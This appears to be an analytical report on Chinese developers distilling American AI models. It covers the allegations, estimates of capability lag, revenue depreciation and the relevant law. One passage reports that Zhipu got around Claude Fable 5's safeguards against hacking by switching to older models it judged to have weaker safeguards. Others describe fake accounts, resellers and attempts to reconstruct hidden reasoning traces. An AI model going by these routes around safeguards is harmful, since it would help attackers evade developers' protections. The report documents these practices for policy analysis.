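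Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 in one ten-day period and returned Claude's answers as if its own model, Kimi, had written them. It kept at least some of these exchanges for training. Forwarding gave Moonshot realistic prompts with strong answers. It also sent customers' confidential data to a company they had not chosen to deal with, and some of those customers may have credited Kimi with Claude's work.

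Xiaomi took its prompts from saved conversations between its own model and users, many of them from a free trial, and replayed them through Claude. Zhipu first tried to collect hacking skills from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best generally available model at the time. Fable's safeguards against hacking made the results poor, so Zhipu's employees switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards.

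### Buying access from resellers

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies mostly went through resellers. The resellers serve Chinese developers, researchers and other users who want American models, and they mix their customers' requests together. One reseller of Claude access has made more than 50,000 sales on Chinese shopping sites, according to CNAS, and another company lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary expenses.

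Some resellers also save their customers' conversations and sell them. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such transcripts and that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. A copier that buys transcripts can train on Claude's answers without querying Claude, so a developer that counts the copier's queries will miss this copying. Developers will also miss many requests sent through cloud companies. Amazon, for example, promises customers that it won't share their inputs and outputs with the developers whose models it hosts. But a developer may also count too many requests, because some that look like part of a campaign may come from a reseller's ordinary users, who have no interest in training a model.

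Outsiders cannot independently correct for errors in either direction. The Special Competitive Studies Project, another Washington group that takes the threat seriously, warns in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that nobody has independently verified the providers' counts, which cover different periods. The counts are still good evidence of querying on a very large scale. Anthropic has named the companies, described particular operations and staked its reputation on the attribution, although it has a commercial interest in keeping competitors away from its models.

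### The government's list of models

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (listed under its international name, Z.AI) of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

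The agencies say the targets varied by company. DeepSeek sought reasoning, legal skills and writing, while Moonshot wanted software engineering and mathematics. Alibaba also collected customer-service dialogue, MiniMax collected reasoning traces, and StepFun wanted better coding and agentic skills. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development, not just a supplement to it. That evidence shows how much effort the companies made, but not how much their models improved.

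The agencies say DeepSeek drew on twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of those models existed.

| Models on the agencies' list | First public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 |
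| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match any OpenAI model names. At least eight of the twelve came out after R1, and three came out after the campaign supposedly ended. DeepSeek released updated versions of V3 and R1 during 2025, so the agencies may have grouped several versions under the original names. That would explain most of the list, but not the end date.

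These errors matter for the argument about cheap copying because the original V3 and R1 made DeepSeek famous for matching American models at low cost, and most of the listed models can't have contributed to either. The list also leaves out o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that R1 rivalled. The errors don't show that DeepSeek never distilled American models. The agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it excludes the true cost of the distilled data, but even buying R1's whole fine-tuning set at $25 per million tokens would have added only $160,000.

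Other entries raise similar doubts. The agencies list Gemini 3 Pro among the sources for MiniMax's M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, the month before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. The agencies may again have meant a later version of M2. The sources listed for Moonshot include GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download, so Moonshot could have used it without querying OpenAI.

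### Did Kimi K3 learn from Fable 5?

The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The dispute began in July 2026, when Moonshot launched K3 and said it performed competitively with Fable 5, then the most advanced model widely available (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). A week later, Kratsios publicly accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Fable (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable* (Park, 2026) reports that Kratsios also alleged Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand to get around export controls, and that the company had not responded.

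Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, wrote that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have set a world record by training a frontier model in 15 days. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that several AI experts called the accusation political or reckless and pointed to the lack of published evidence.

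The window was longer than Xian's joke suggests. Fable 5 was available before 1 July, since Anthropic sent its letter about Alibaba two days before access to Fable was restricted, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Fable was therefore first available at least 33 days before K3's launch. Moonshot also would not have needed to train the whole model in that time, because it could have pre-trained K3 earlier and added Fable's answers during fine-tuning. One pass through 400 billion tokens would take less than two days on 2,000 H100s, by the earlier estimate for a student the size of V4-Pro.

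But collecting and filtering the answers also takes time, as does the reinforcement learning that follows fine-tuning. Given the timing, Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 or Zhipu's GLM-5.2, although it could help later models.

Anthropic's September report also gives the agencies little support. The Moonshot requests it describes went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older and less capable series of Claude models, and the only company it connects with Fable is Zhipu. The agencies may have evidence from cloud companies or intelligence sources that Anthropic lacks, but they haven't published it. K3 may well have learned from Claude, because Moonshot had been querying Claude on a large scale since at least the previous winter. Opus is a more likely source than Fable, because Moonshot had months to use Opus's answers.

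### China's replies and the Chinese documents

Chinese officials have mostly defended distillation itself. China's Ministry of Commerce has called it neutral and common. When US Commerce Department officials raised the issue at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a Reuters investigation that AsiaOne published in November.

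Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, has testified that AI companies generally distil one another's models. If so, Chinese companies are doing on a large scale what their American competitors also do, and part of the capability they gain may come from ordinary industry practice. Neither Musk's testimony nor the ministry's defence addresses the fake accounts and stolen credentials, which are Anthropic's main objections.

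Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. This evidence is valuable because it comes from the people doing the distilling. In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and training a Qwen model with 72 billion weights on the resulting 10,750 examples. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers wrote that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese, and had refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models on it. A February 2026 paper, partly by researchers at the food-delivery company Meituan, used GPT-4o's plans for dividing programming work among several AI agents.

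A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse one expensive query. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that military researchers had also trained Chinese systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

The documents confirm that distillation from American models is widespread and that Chinese researchers see nothing shameful in it. They are weaker evidence about frontier models, because the published projects use thousands of examples, not millions, and mostly train small models for particular tasks. In its documents, the government encourages distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through Chinese manufacturing, but it doesn't tell companies to use American models as teachers.

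### Would companies pay for something that didn't help?

CNAS argues that the companies' behaviour suggests distillation is useful to them. They are technically skilled, compete in a tough market, and have put a lot of money and effort into these campaigns, which CNAS says would be "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation didn't work. It adds that a researcher at Fudan University has urged Chinese companies to stop relying on shortcuts, and that a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm in an interview that the practice is widespread. China also has a less developed industry that supplies expert-written examples and reinforcement learning environments, so its developers may depend on American models for this data.

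The argument supports the claim that the queries bring some benefit, but not necessarily a large one. They are so cheap that a modest gain justifies them. The laboratory in the earlier budget, which spends $10 million on queries and $285 million on everything else, would save money overall if the queries saved it more than $10 million, or about 3.5% of its other spending. A company might also buy them as insurance, because its competitors do, or because its engineers want Claude's help with their own work.

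The companies' behavior after their first campaigns is more persuasive. Moonshot's reported exchanges rose from 3.4 million to 23 million, and DeepSeek's from 150,000 to 12.1 million. Forwarded customer requests account for some of the increase, and better detection may account for more. Still, companies that had seen the results of training on Claude's answers went to considerable trouble to get more of them. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the copiers collected, but it gave no figures.

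A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

CNAS concedes that nobody outside the companies can settle this by measurement. Training a Chinese developer's model with and without the American outputs would require the developer's base model, its private training data and the distilled text, which is scattered across many American providers' records. The training runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The result might soon be out of date, because copiers now use American models to clean data and grade answers as well as to write examples.

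Comparing finished models doesn't reveal the role of distillation either. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and software tests than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation could explain that pattern if technical skills are easier to extract, or Chinese developers, who have fewer chips, may have chosen to concentrate on the skills that customers pay for.

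## How quickly rivals catch up in the market

If training on a rival's answers helps as much as US officials believe, it should reduce how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. Several groups have estimated that lag for 2026, and their results range from about one and a half to eight months, depending mainly on which tests they use.

### Measuring the lag

Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. Its measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines many benchmarks, even though few models have taken all of them. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the method. Each model has a single underlying capability $C$, and each benchmark has a difficulty $D$ and a slope $a$. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

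$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

A benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model scores 50% on it, and its slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. Software finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. GPT-5 has a capability of 150 on this scale.

The average gap between open and closed models was 8 points. With an invented slope of 0.2, a model at 150 would score 50% on a benchmark of difficulty 150, and a model at 158 would score 83%. Both would score 98% or more on a benchmark of difficulty 130, and they would score 2% and 8% on one of difficulty 170. An index needs many tests because the same difference in capability can look large or negligible on a single one.

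To convert the gap in points into months, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. That is between the scores of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five days apart in November 2025, so K2.6 was about five months behind at release. The four-month average counts an open model as having caught up when the scores are too uncertain to show that the closed model is better. If the open model must have the higher estimated score, the average rises to six months.

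In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models were an average of seven months behind American ones from 2023 to December 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Its test was also stricter, counting models as equal only if they scored within one point of each other. The difference between the four-month and seven-month estimates is therefore partly due to the method as well as the period.

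In later updates on single skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in hacking and about seven months in a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

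| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4, nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, preliminary ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
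| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

### Does each catch-up take half as long?

The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks followers are catching up faster. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. They conclude that this time has halved with each era.

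Leading developers also sped up. Dividing each catch-up time by the average interval between leading releases gives a rather different picture:

| Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken | Days between leading releases | Catch-up time in releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months | 213 | 2.4 |
| o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months | 120 | 2.2 |
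| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 51 | 3.6 |

The 17 months are counted from GPT-3.5 Turbo's release in March 2023. By the time a follower matches the model that opened an era, the leaders have released two to four more models, and that number hasn't fallen. This fits Epoch AI's finding that the average lag behind the current frontier was three months up to October 2025 and four months afterwards. The halving is also based on very few cases. If the third era starts with GPT-5.2, which did better than Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's own tests, the last reduction was from 8.5 months to 6.

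### Why scores can overstate parity

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. K3 came first in a test of building web pages, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In results published by Moonshot, K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks.

Moonshot chose those 35 benchmarks. scaling01 points out that 24 of them tested vision or agentic tasks, and none tested hacking, biology or work with very long documents. Agentic tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, on which K3 was only about six weeks behind. K3 scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Moonshot had left out.

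The gap was even wider in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest American models turned an average of 20 flaws into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while K3 turned none. In an attack on a simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

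A developer can also train for public benchmarks fairly easily, by building reinforcement learning tasks that closely resemble the questions. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers train harder for the public ones. K3 may beat Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's composite score, but Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work.

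Comparing release dates also misses part of the leaders' advantage. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, and SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic finished the model behind Fable 5 about 114 days before Fable 5 came out. Followers may also wait before release, though scaling01 thinks American developers' longer safety testing could add about a month to the true gap. Delaying release protects a developer against copying, since nobody can query a model that isn't on sale, but it also postpones income from the model.

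### Other explanations for a short lag

A developer can nearly catch up with the leader without training on the leader's outputs. When OpenAI showed that a model could learn to reason at length, other developers knew the approach was worth a large investment. Researchers change employers, talk to each other and work out methods from public hints. Epoch AI also says that companies with little computing power have developed ideas of their own, including DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method. Any of these routes, or starting from a free open-weight model, would look the same as distillation on a chart of scores.

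Zhipu (Z.AI) released GLM-5 in February 2026, six days after Claude Opus 4.6. Many people on social media called it a cut-price Opus, though Fast Company Middle East says there is no suggestion that it borrowed from Opus. Six days would have been too short to collect, filter and train on Opus 4.6's answers, although Zhipu could have used earlier Claude models. GLM-5 was also less similar to Opus 4.6 than the comments implied, scoring 146.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) compared with 155.3 for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, had scored slightly higher than GLM-5.

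If distillation were the main way rivals catch up, one might expect the lag to shrink as extraction grew. scaling01 finds that Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since roughly August to October 2025, but lists several other possible reasons, including that some benchmarks are easy to train for and that it is easier to follow an approach someone else has found. On the ECI, the lag was slightly longer in early 2026 than before.

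Distillation could have helped Chinese developers even if their lag stayed steady. American developers have far more computing power, so Chinese developers might have fallen further behind without answers from American models. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has suggested that the gap may really be widening. Separating the effect of distillation from other causes would require a period in which access to those answers changed and little else did.

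### Two restrictions at once

In late 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation, Reuters reported that the changes had slowed Chinese developers (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to a person familiar with the matter.

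Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, and KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) relays a report that these chips were decisive for Kimi K3. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this practice, which complicates the experiment. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that provides companies from China and other embargoed countries with more than the computing power of about 750 H100s. According to the Reuters report, the rule could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

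The timing suggests that the defences against distillation had an effect of their own. Z.AI was due to release GLM-5.5 within days of the new rule, so most of the delay must have built up earlier, unless data centres had already begun turning Chinese customers away. Moonshot's longer interval is a forecast of what would happen without the chips. The only delay that has already happened therefore seems to be partly due to limits on distillation, while the larger delays that people expect seem to be due to limits on computing power.

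This evidence is weak because it comes from anonymous insiders, and only one of them linked the delay to distillation. GLM-5.5 also has about 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, which Z.AI released that same week. Developers often miss dates when they scale up that much, and nobody knows when Z.AI would have finished with full access to Claude and GPT.

The two restrictions should slow different parts of the work. Pre-training a model like V4-Pro on 750 H100s would take more than a year, by the earlier estimate of 6.8 million chip-hours, while fine-tuning it on 400 billion tokens of a rival's answers would take less than five days. A company that lost its chips would get stuck in pre-training or reinforcement learning, even if it kept its access to Claude. If it lost only Claude, it would lack good examples to train on. Reuters' sources don't say at which stage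 GLM-5.5 fell behind.

The effects also multiply. Suppose a rival's answers let a company train with a third of the computing, in line with Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving, and the chip rule halves the number of chips it can rent. Losing the answers alone would triple the training time, losing half the chips alone would double it, and losing both would make it six times as long. There would be no correct way to divide that delay between the two causes.

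Comparing companies might eventually help separate the effect of losing API answers from that of losing chips. A developer that trains on chips inside China but used to query Claude has lost only the answers, while one that rents chips abroad and learns from open-weight teachers has lost only the chips. Moonshot could complicate this comparison because it has started distilling Google's and Meta's models now that OpenAI and Anthropic have shut it out, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. Moonshot evidently still wants the answers, and two developers can't cut off access to them if others with models of similar quality keep selling it.

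### Cheap alternatives and rising revenue

Chinese models cost much less per token. At the prices given earlier, V4-Pro's output costs between a quarter and a thirteenth as much as Claude's. The difference per finished task can be much smaller, since some models need more tokens than others and OpenAI and Google also sell cheap models. CAISI compared V4 with OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini on seven benchmarks. V4 was cheaper on five, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

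American companies are certainly using open models. A November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees, covered by The Record, names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users of Chinese open-weight models. Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for customers, handles over 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

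Yet Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, Nolan reported from the company's filing. Z.AI's revenue for all of 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, so Anthropic earned about 160 times as much in one quarter. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because Z.AI has been doubling its revenue every year and because anyone can run its open-weight models without paying it.

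Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. A company that was losing its customers to copies would have little reason to pay extra for more capacity. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth also slowed, from about 144% (roughly $6.8 billion) in the second quarter to 47% ($5.4 billion) in the third. The slowdown coincided with the release of Kimi K3 and other strong open-weight models, so competition from them may have contributed. But few companies could keep growing by 144% a quarter, even without rivals.

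These figures show that copying has not yet destroyed the market for frontier models, but they don't show how much Anthropic would have earned without copying. In a market growing this fast, a developer can lose a lot of business to cheaper rivals and still report record sales.

### How long a lead earns money

The best evidence on how quickly a model loses customers comes from *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026). The paper follows 358 model versions from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing a line of code. A version's weights don't wear out, so any loss of revenue share comes from changes outside the model.

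The typical frontier version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its initial rise, three-quarters within twenty weeks, and 96% within a year. Newer versions from rival developers took about four-fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers stay with one company. Price cuts on older models accounted for almost none of the loss.

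Zhang and colleagues explain the speed with a simple formula. If a version's rivals keep up with the frontier, its share falls each year by

$$\theta\,(1-s)\,g$$

on a logarithmic scale. Here $s$ is the version's own share, $g$ is the yearly growth in capability at the frontier, and $\theta$ measures how strongly customers respond to capability. They estimate $\theta$ at 2.74, so a model that is one standard deviation more capable attracts about 15 times as many customers. With $g$ at 1.03 standard deviations a year and $s$ at 1.6%, the formula gives 2.78, which means a loss of 94% in a year. The measured loss to other models was 2.56, or 92%.

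Anthropic could grow alongside cheap competitors partly because customers wanted better models. On OpenRouter, the price of a given level of capability fell by 71% a year, but the average price customers paid per token fell by only 17%, because they spent most of the saving on better models.

We can roughly estimate how much a version earns before a follower matches it by assuming that its market share halves every twelve weeks after the initial rise. We also assume that the market either stays the same size or grows as fast as the leading developers' revenue has recently grown, roughly threefold a year at OpenAI and 4.5-fold at Anthropic.

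| Follower's lag | Version's share left | Revenue already earned, no market growth | Threefold growth | 4.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 37% | 63% | 47% | 40% |
| 6 months | 22% | 78% | 62% | 53% |
| 8 months | 13% | 87% | 72% | 63% |

If copying shortened the lag from eight months to four, about another quarter of a version's revenue would come after customers had an equally capable alternative. The developer wouldn't lose all of that quarter, because some customers would stay. Much of the decline in the table also comes from other frontier developers, who would release better models even if nobody copied.

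Developers must recover their costs quickly either way. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, with a 60% profit margin on each sale and a market growing 2.7-fold to 4.5-fold a year, a version's annualized revenue four weeks after launch must be 2.6 to 3.1 times its development cost. A $250 million training run would require annualized revenue of $650 million to $780 million. The $5 billion estimated earlier for a whole generation of models would require $13 billion to $16 billion, about a fifth of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

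OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to switch models. Large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly, are absent from the marketplace. How quickly a model version loses share also varies by use. In programming, which makes up half the marketplace's classified traffic and was a main target of the extraction campaigns, a version's share halves in nine weeks. In role-play it takes seven months, and in translation share did not measurably decline over the first year.

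When an old version loses its customers, the developer still has the data, methods and base models behind it, which help it build the next version. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's lead in capability takes about 12 to 17 months to halve, far longer than a single version's share of revenue takes. A copier that trains on a version's answers gets little of this know-how, and by the time it has caught up with that version, most customers who can easily switch have moved on to something newer.

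## What the law protects

A developer would keep its lead longer if the law stopped rivals from training on its model's answers. American law protects the model's weights, which the developer keeps on its own servers, far more than the answers it sells. No American court has yet decided whether a company may train on a competitor's outputs, so lawyers must reason from older cases about insurance quotes, police databases and song lyrics.

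### Weights

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Weights on a guarded server and unpublished training methods easily fit this definition. Someone who steals them can be sued under the Defend Trade Secrets Act and prosecuted under the Economic Espionage Act. In January 2026 a jury found Linwei Ding guilty of taking confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips. According to Toner, this was the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act.

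Trade secret law is less effective at protecting knowledge that departing employees remember. xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its staff and encouraging them to steal source code and other secrets. A federal judge dismissed the suit for good in June 2026, ruling that asking a new employee about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026). Had the case continued, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used the secrets. The law firm Beck Reed Riden expects proof of use to be among the hardest questions in such cases (*The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*).

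Copyright is a doubtful basis for protecting weights because it requires a human author. Engineers write the training software, which copyright does cover, and choose the model's design and data, but the software sets the value of each weight. A developer could argue that its engineers shape the weights much as a photographer shapes a photograph. The billions it spent on training wouldn't be enough, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that effort alone doesn't earn copyright. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that most weights probably have no copyright. If so, the licences on open-weight models depend on contract, and may not bind someone who gets the file from a third party.

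A Chinese court has also protected model weights, under unfair competition law. In June 2020 Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, launched an effect that turns a user's face into a cartoon character, using a model it had trained on artists' hand-drawn characters. Fifty days later, a company called Yiruike launched a very similar effect in its own app. On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a ruling for Douyin, in what is believed to be the first Chinese case of its kind (National Law Review, *Beijing Intellectual Property Court*, 2025). The court held that copyright didn't protect the model's structure and parameters, but that using them without permission was unfair competition.

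Douyin won without direct proof of copying. The court considered whether Yiruike could have obtained the model, found the two models nearly identical in structure and in the numbers in some layers, and noted that Yiruike couldn't show it had developed its own model. China's Supreme People's Court has since published the ruling as an example for other courts, according to National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025).

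That comparison wouldn't detect a model trained on API answers, because its weights would be different, but the court's reasoning could still apply. The court objected that Yiruike had saved itself the cost of drawing and training, then competed for the same users within weeks, contrary to accepted business ethics. Anthropic could make a similar objection to an extraction campaign, but it doesn't sell Claude in China and would struggle to show that it had lost customers there.

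American law once had a similar doctrine. In 1918 the Supreme Court stopped a news agency from copying a competitor's fresh reports, reasoning that it was trying to reap where it had not sown. Courts have since narrowed the doctrine almost to nothing, largely because federal copyright law now overrides most such claims.

### Outputs

Copyright is even less likely to protect a model's outputs than its weights. A federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a copyrighted work needs a human author, and a model's answer usually has none. A customer who contributes enough to an answer might count as its author, but then the customer, not the developer, would own the copyright. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms have generally given customers whatever rights exist in the answers anyway.

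Patents can cover a training method or a model design, but training on a model's answers doesn't by itself use either. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) says frontier developers haven't claimed that it does. To get a patent, a developer would also have to publish the invention, which would give rivals know-how that the answers don't reveal.

Trade secret law is hard to apply to text that any customer can obtain. It doesn't protect readily accessible information, and it allows reverse engineering, which means working out how a product was made by studying it (Bloomberg Law, *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit*).

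The most helpful case for developers is *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife kept a database of life-insurance premiums, and anyone could get quotes from it on a public website. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days (Beck Reed Riden, *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*). In 2020 a federal appeals court held that no single quote was a trade secret, but that taking so many could amount to stealing the database. It upheld a judgment for Compulife on that claim in 2024.

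Extraction campaigns resemble the bot in the Compulife case in scale and method. But that bot was collecting quotes from a finite database, and enough quotes would reproduce much of it. A model generates its answers on request, and even 400 billion tokens of them don't reproduce its weights. Sokhansanj considers Compulife the outer limit of the trade-secret argument, and adds that the case also involved allegations of copied software code. Developers can reply that their customers, unlike visitors to a public website, agree not to train competing models. Beck Reed Riden considers it an open question whether breaking such a promise turns lawful reverse engineering into theft.

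Reasoning traces are a better candidate, because developers deliberately hide them. Sokhansanj accepts that obtaining full hidden traces would change the legal analysis, but wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence of copiers obtaining them. That judgement now looks too confident, because Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of trying to reconstruct Claude's traces, and in September the US agencies said MiniMax had collected traces. A developer would still have to show that the copier got the hidden text itself, because a copier who reconstructs the reasoning from the summaries that customers see has taken nothing secret.

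Toner also suggests that if distillation lets a company recreate a competitor's training data, a court might treat that as acquiring a trade secret by improper means. Developers pay experts for training examples and keep those examples confidential. But a model normally writes new text in the style of the examples, so a developer would have trouble proving that a particular answer revealed a particular secret.

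### What terms of service can enforce

Frontier developers' terms generally forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models. If a customer does so anyway, the developer can close the account. Getting compensation or a court order is harder, and when Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024, no developer had tried.

One obstacle is preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims, including contract claims, that are equivalent to copyright claims. In *ML Genius v. Google*, the lyrics website Genius accused Google of breaching the site's terms by copying its song transcriptions. Genius had hidden a watermark in the apostrophes, and the same pattern appeared in Google's search results. A federal appeals court still ruled against Genius in 2022, because the claim was essentially about copying and Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics. Other courts have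 been more willing to enforce such terms, reasoning that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who agree to it.

A ban on training with outputs closely resembles copyright in those outputs, so copyright law may preempt it. Henderson and Lemley doubt that developers can escape preemption by arguing that the outputs have no copyright, since preemption also covers other things that copyright doesn't protect, such as the facts in a book. Terms about other conduct, such as giving a true name or staying within usage limits, should be easier to enforce because they don't resemble copyright.

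A contract also can't bind a company that never accepted it. SenseTime, which Anthropic says bought saved conversations from resellers, may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms.

### Why false accounts give a stronger claim

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database, which he was allowed to use but not for that purpose. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded authorised access, because the Act covers entering parts of a computer that are closed to the user, not using open parts for an improper purpose. A customer with a valid account therefore doesn't break this law by training a competing model on the API's answers.

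A copier is more likely to be liable under the CFAA once a developer has blocked its access. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held a company liable because it kept collecting data after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its network addresses. Sokhansanj cites a later case, *United States v. Cuomo*, in which another appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered others' credentials on a public state website to get protected records. Creating new false accounts after a ban looks quite similar. A first account under a false name is less clear, since a court might decide that a sign-up form anyone can complete barely restricts access.

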